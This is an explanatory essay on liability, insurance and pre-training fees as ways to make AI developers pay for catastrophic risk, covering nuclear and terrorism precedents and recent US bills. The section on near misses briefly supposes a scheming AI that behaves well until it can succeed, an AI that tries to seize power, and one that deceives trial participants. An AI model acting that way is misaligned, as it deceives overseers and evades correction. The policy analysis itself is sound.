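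Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, after hearing experts who disagree enormously. Trout thinks the awards would be so unpredictable that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula instead, under which damages would rise with each item the accident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds that formula arbitrary. He argues that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to the payment they expect. A jury would also know how the system failed, unlike a regulator writing rules beforehand.

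But bankruptcy limits how much a developer pays, so even random errors in jury awards would weaken the incentive. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets would pay either $20 billion or $100 billion, an average of $60 billion.

### When there are few near misses

A developer has little to fear from punitive damages if its system is unlikely to cause a small accident before a catastrophe. A scheming AI, for example, might behave perfectly until it could succeed. Weil accepts that other policies would be needed in that case. But he thinks a dangerous system could reveal itself early in several ways, such as by trying to seize power and failing, or by pursuing a narrow goal without caring whether anyone finds out. The threat of damages would deter developers as long as they expected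 such accidents, and if it worked well enough, few would happen.

A jury applying Weil's formula to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have to decide how likely the agents involved had been to cause a catastrophe, a probability that analysts can't yet estimate.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a filter that keeps an AI from deceiving trial participants cuts the chance of a related accident from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, while the chance of a catastrophe stays at 1 in 10,000. If the award for the accident is still $10 billion, the developer's expected payment falls from $1 billion to $100 million, although the expected harm from a catastrophe hasn't changed.

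Weil's answer is to make damages depend on how far the measures that would have prevented the accident would also prevent a catastrophe. An accident that a superficial filter could have stopped would then lead to a smaller award. This would reduce the incentive for superficial fixes, but jurors would have to estimate another difficult quantity. Damages would also not cover the catastrophic risk unless the system was likely to cause another accident more closely related to that risk.

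A developer that considers catastrophe impossible may ignore the threat of damages, so Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to insure itself would not be allowed to release the system. Because so little cover is for sale in 2026, a strict version of this rule could block the release of systems that regulators believe could cause a trillion-dollar accident.

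### A fee before training

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that governments charge developers of the largest AI models a fee before each training run. Governments could then collect the money without waiting for an accident or relying on courts to survive one. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and a panel of experts would estimate their probabilities. For a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the full fee would be $1 billion.

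Nobody can check the experts' answers against the truth, so Trout would pay them using a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a system of a given size has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the experts predicted.

Suppose they predict that 20% will answer yes, but 30% do. A "yes" then scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. A "no" was less common than expected, at 70% instead of 80%, so it scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13.

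Honest answers have the best expected score because people's own opinions influence what they expect others to think. An expert who finds the danger convincing will usually expect more people to agree than a sceptic would. That expert therefore thinks "yes" will probably be more common than the whole group predicts, and so expects to score best by answering "yes". A sceptic has the same reason to answer "no".

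The method works only if each expert believes that enough of the others are honest, and developers have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would therefore choose mostly independent experts, fine anyone who colludes, and possibly leave out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Those answers would then affect only its competitors' fees, which would give the developer a reason to exaggerate the danger.

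Experts can also be honest and wrong, and the truth serum can't identify which ones are right. If half the panel put the chance of the $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000 and half put it at 1 in 100, the fee would be about $50 billion using the ordinary average of their estimates and $10 billion using the geometric mean.

The fee also has to reward safety. Trout criticises an older system of nuclear fees that depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator couldn't reduce them by running the plant more carefully. He suggests basing the AI fee on the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A fee based only on computing would have the same flaw as the nuclear one. Setting a separate fee for each developer would be better, but the experts would then have to judge each developer's safeguards before the system existed. In the AXRP interview,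 Weil doubts that anyone can do this well, which is one of his reasons for preferring liability.

### Why the fee is a tax when the risk is extinction

Trout calls his scheme a disaster insurance programme, and it could work as one if the country survives the disaster, because the government could then compensate the victims. It couldn't compensate anyone after extinction, as Trout acknowledges. For extinction risk, the fee is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for harm or danger they impose on others. A carbon tax is one example, and it can reduce pollution even if the victims never receive the money.

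Competition would push the price of private extinction insurance close to zero. A tax avoids this, because a developer can't seek a lower tax rate unless it trains its systems abroad.

The table compares the fee with Weil's punitive damages, assuming again that a related accident has a 1 in 10 chance:

| Catastrophe | Chance | Fee before training | Damages after a related accident |
|---|---|---|---|
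| $10 trillion disaster | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion | 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $800 billion |
| Extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $80 trillion |

No developer could pay either amount in the last row. A developer that can't pay the fee can't train the system, so the fee works as a ban. Under liability, the developer could still train the system and would go bankrupt only if the smaller accident happened. A fee is therefore more effective against a large risk, but also more harmful if the experts have greatly exaggerated the danger.

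Trout would spend the money partly on safety research, which companies underfund because their competitors benefit too. Under his matching formula, the government adds more to projects that several developers support. If only one developer gives $100 million to a project, the government adds nothing, but if four developers give $25 million each, it adds $300 million.

### What the nuclear industry's scheme shows

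The United States has had a special liability law for nuclear accidents, the Price-Anderson Act, since 1957. Its arrangements for paying the public have three layers:

1. **Private insurance.** The owners of each large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of cover, the most that insurers offer. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site. The insurers' pool that sells this cover, American Nuclear Insurers, still gives the limit as $500 million.
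2. **The rest of the industry.** If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. That adds $15 billion. With a possible 5% surcharge, the first two layers can pay about $16.3 billion.
3. **Congress.** The industry owes nothing above that limit. Congress must decide whether victims should receive more, but the Act doesn't say where the money would come from, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) points out.

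Trout and colleagues describe the third layer as government cover, but victims have no guarantee of receiving anything from it. Payment from the second layer could also be slow, because owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. At that rate, collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years.

The scheme has worked well for small claims. After Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. No accident has used up the first layer, so the other two are untested. The Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the scheme's limit for a similar US accident would be $47.8 billion.

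Supporters of the Act say it made private investment in nuclear power possible and guarantees money for victims. Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents.

The Act may also encourage owners to watch one another, since each might have to pay for another's accident. The industry has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that the institute once got two top executives dismissed by telling their company's board and the government regulator about warnings they had ignored. This is good evidence that companies can police one another, but weaker evidence that shared liability leads them to do so, because nuclear companies also face strict regulation and depend on the same fragile public trust.

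Trout recommends making AI developers alone liable for catastrophic accidents, regardless of fault, up to a limit, and requiring them to carry insurance for that amount. He suggests that raising the limit far above about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it safer. Weil opposes a limit. He argues that engineers know how to make nuclear reactors safe but nobody knows how to make the most advanced AI safe, so developers should bear the whole risk.

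Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a higher legal limit combined with compulsory insurance would put more money at stake. But somebody would have to supply the insurance, and $200 billion is about 12 times the $16.3 billion that the first two nuclear layers can pay. Five AI developers could match the $15 billion second layer by promising $3 billion each, but the two layers together would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

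### Terrorism cover, mutuals and catastrophe bonds

The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused about $56 billion in direct losses in 2026 dollars, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism, and the federal government agreed to share future losses so that insurers would cover it again. Trout and colleagues call this a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it has made insured parties less careful. They suggest that a government supporting AI insurance should get something in return, such as premiums or security requirements. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models.

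AI developers could form a mutual to insure themselves, as nuclear companies have done for their plants. Trout and colleagues also discuss making the rest of the industry pay any damages that a bankrupt developer can't. If five developers could each pay $100 billion, victims could claim up to $500 billion. This would help after a very large accident, but it would cover only 5% of a $10 trillion loss.

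Investors in catastrophe bonds put money in a trust before a disaster and receive interest. If the specified disaster happens, some or all of the money goes to pay claims; otherwise, investors get it back. The money is already set aside when claims arise, but raising it this way is expensive, and such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance.

Some researchers hope to infer from the bond's interest rate how likely investors think an AI disaster is. If investors demand an extra 3 percentage points of interest, for example, they probably think their chance of losing their whole investment is below 3% a year. The rate wouldn't reflect the risk of extinction, because investors who expected to die in it would be no worse off for having bought the bond.

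### Which schemes need a probability

Ordinary strict liability doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because a court only has to decide who caused the harm and how much it cost. Reactor owners can split the costs after an accident, and a government can offer a free guarantee without calculating a price. But these arrangements depend on somebody being able to pay after the disaster, so they give developers little reason to prevent extinction.

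Insurers and bond investors need a probability to set a price, and Trout's experts need one before the system exists. Under Weil's formula, a jury needs to estimate the chance of both the catastrophe and the related accident. Weil argues that regulators face the same problem, because they can't decide how strict a rule should be without some idea of the risk. That is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. Both schemes that could charge developers for a risk of extinction rely on the probabilities that experts dispute most.

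### Bills in 2025 and 2026

Recent American proposals have mostly concerned who can sue after an AI system causes harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures that covers disasters causing, for example, 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. It would make the largest developers strictly liable, and victims could claim the full amount from any developer that helped build the model. The bill doesn't include near-miss damages, a training fee or compulsory insurance, so bankruptcy would still limit a developer's losses.

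The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) and a matching Senate bill would have made developers strictly liable for injuries. The bills concerned harm to people who weren't using the system, according to a press release from the Assembly in which Weil supported them. A developer could have avoided liability by showing that its AI had met the standard of care expected of a person doing the same task. The Senate bill died in June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). Four representatives introduced a successor, *H 8052* (2026), the following February, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee.

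Federal proposals are similar. The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would allow claims for negligence and strict liability (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230*, 2026). In September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI (Grande, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, 2026).

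An Illinois bill would protect AI developers from civil liability for some catastrophes, including ones that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that relies on outside evaluators and the courts. The government could ask a judge to block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The threat of a block could deter a developer even when no court could make it pay afterwards. The judge wouldn't need an exact probability, but would still have to decide whether a disaster was likely enough to justify blocking the model.
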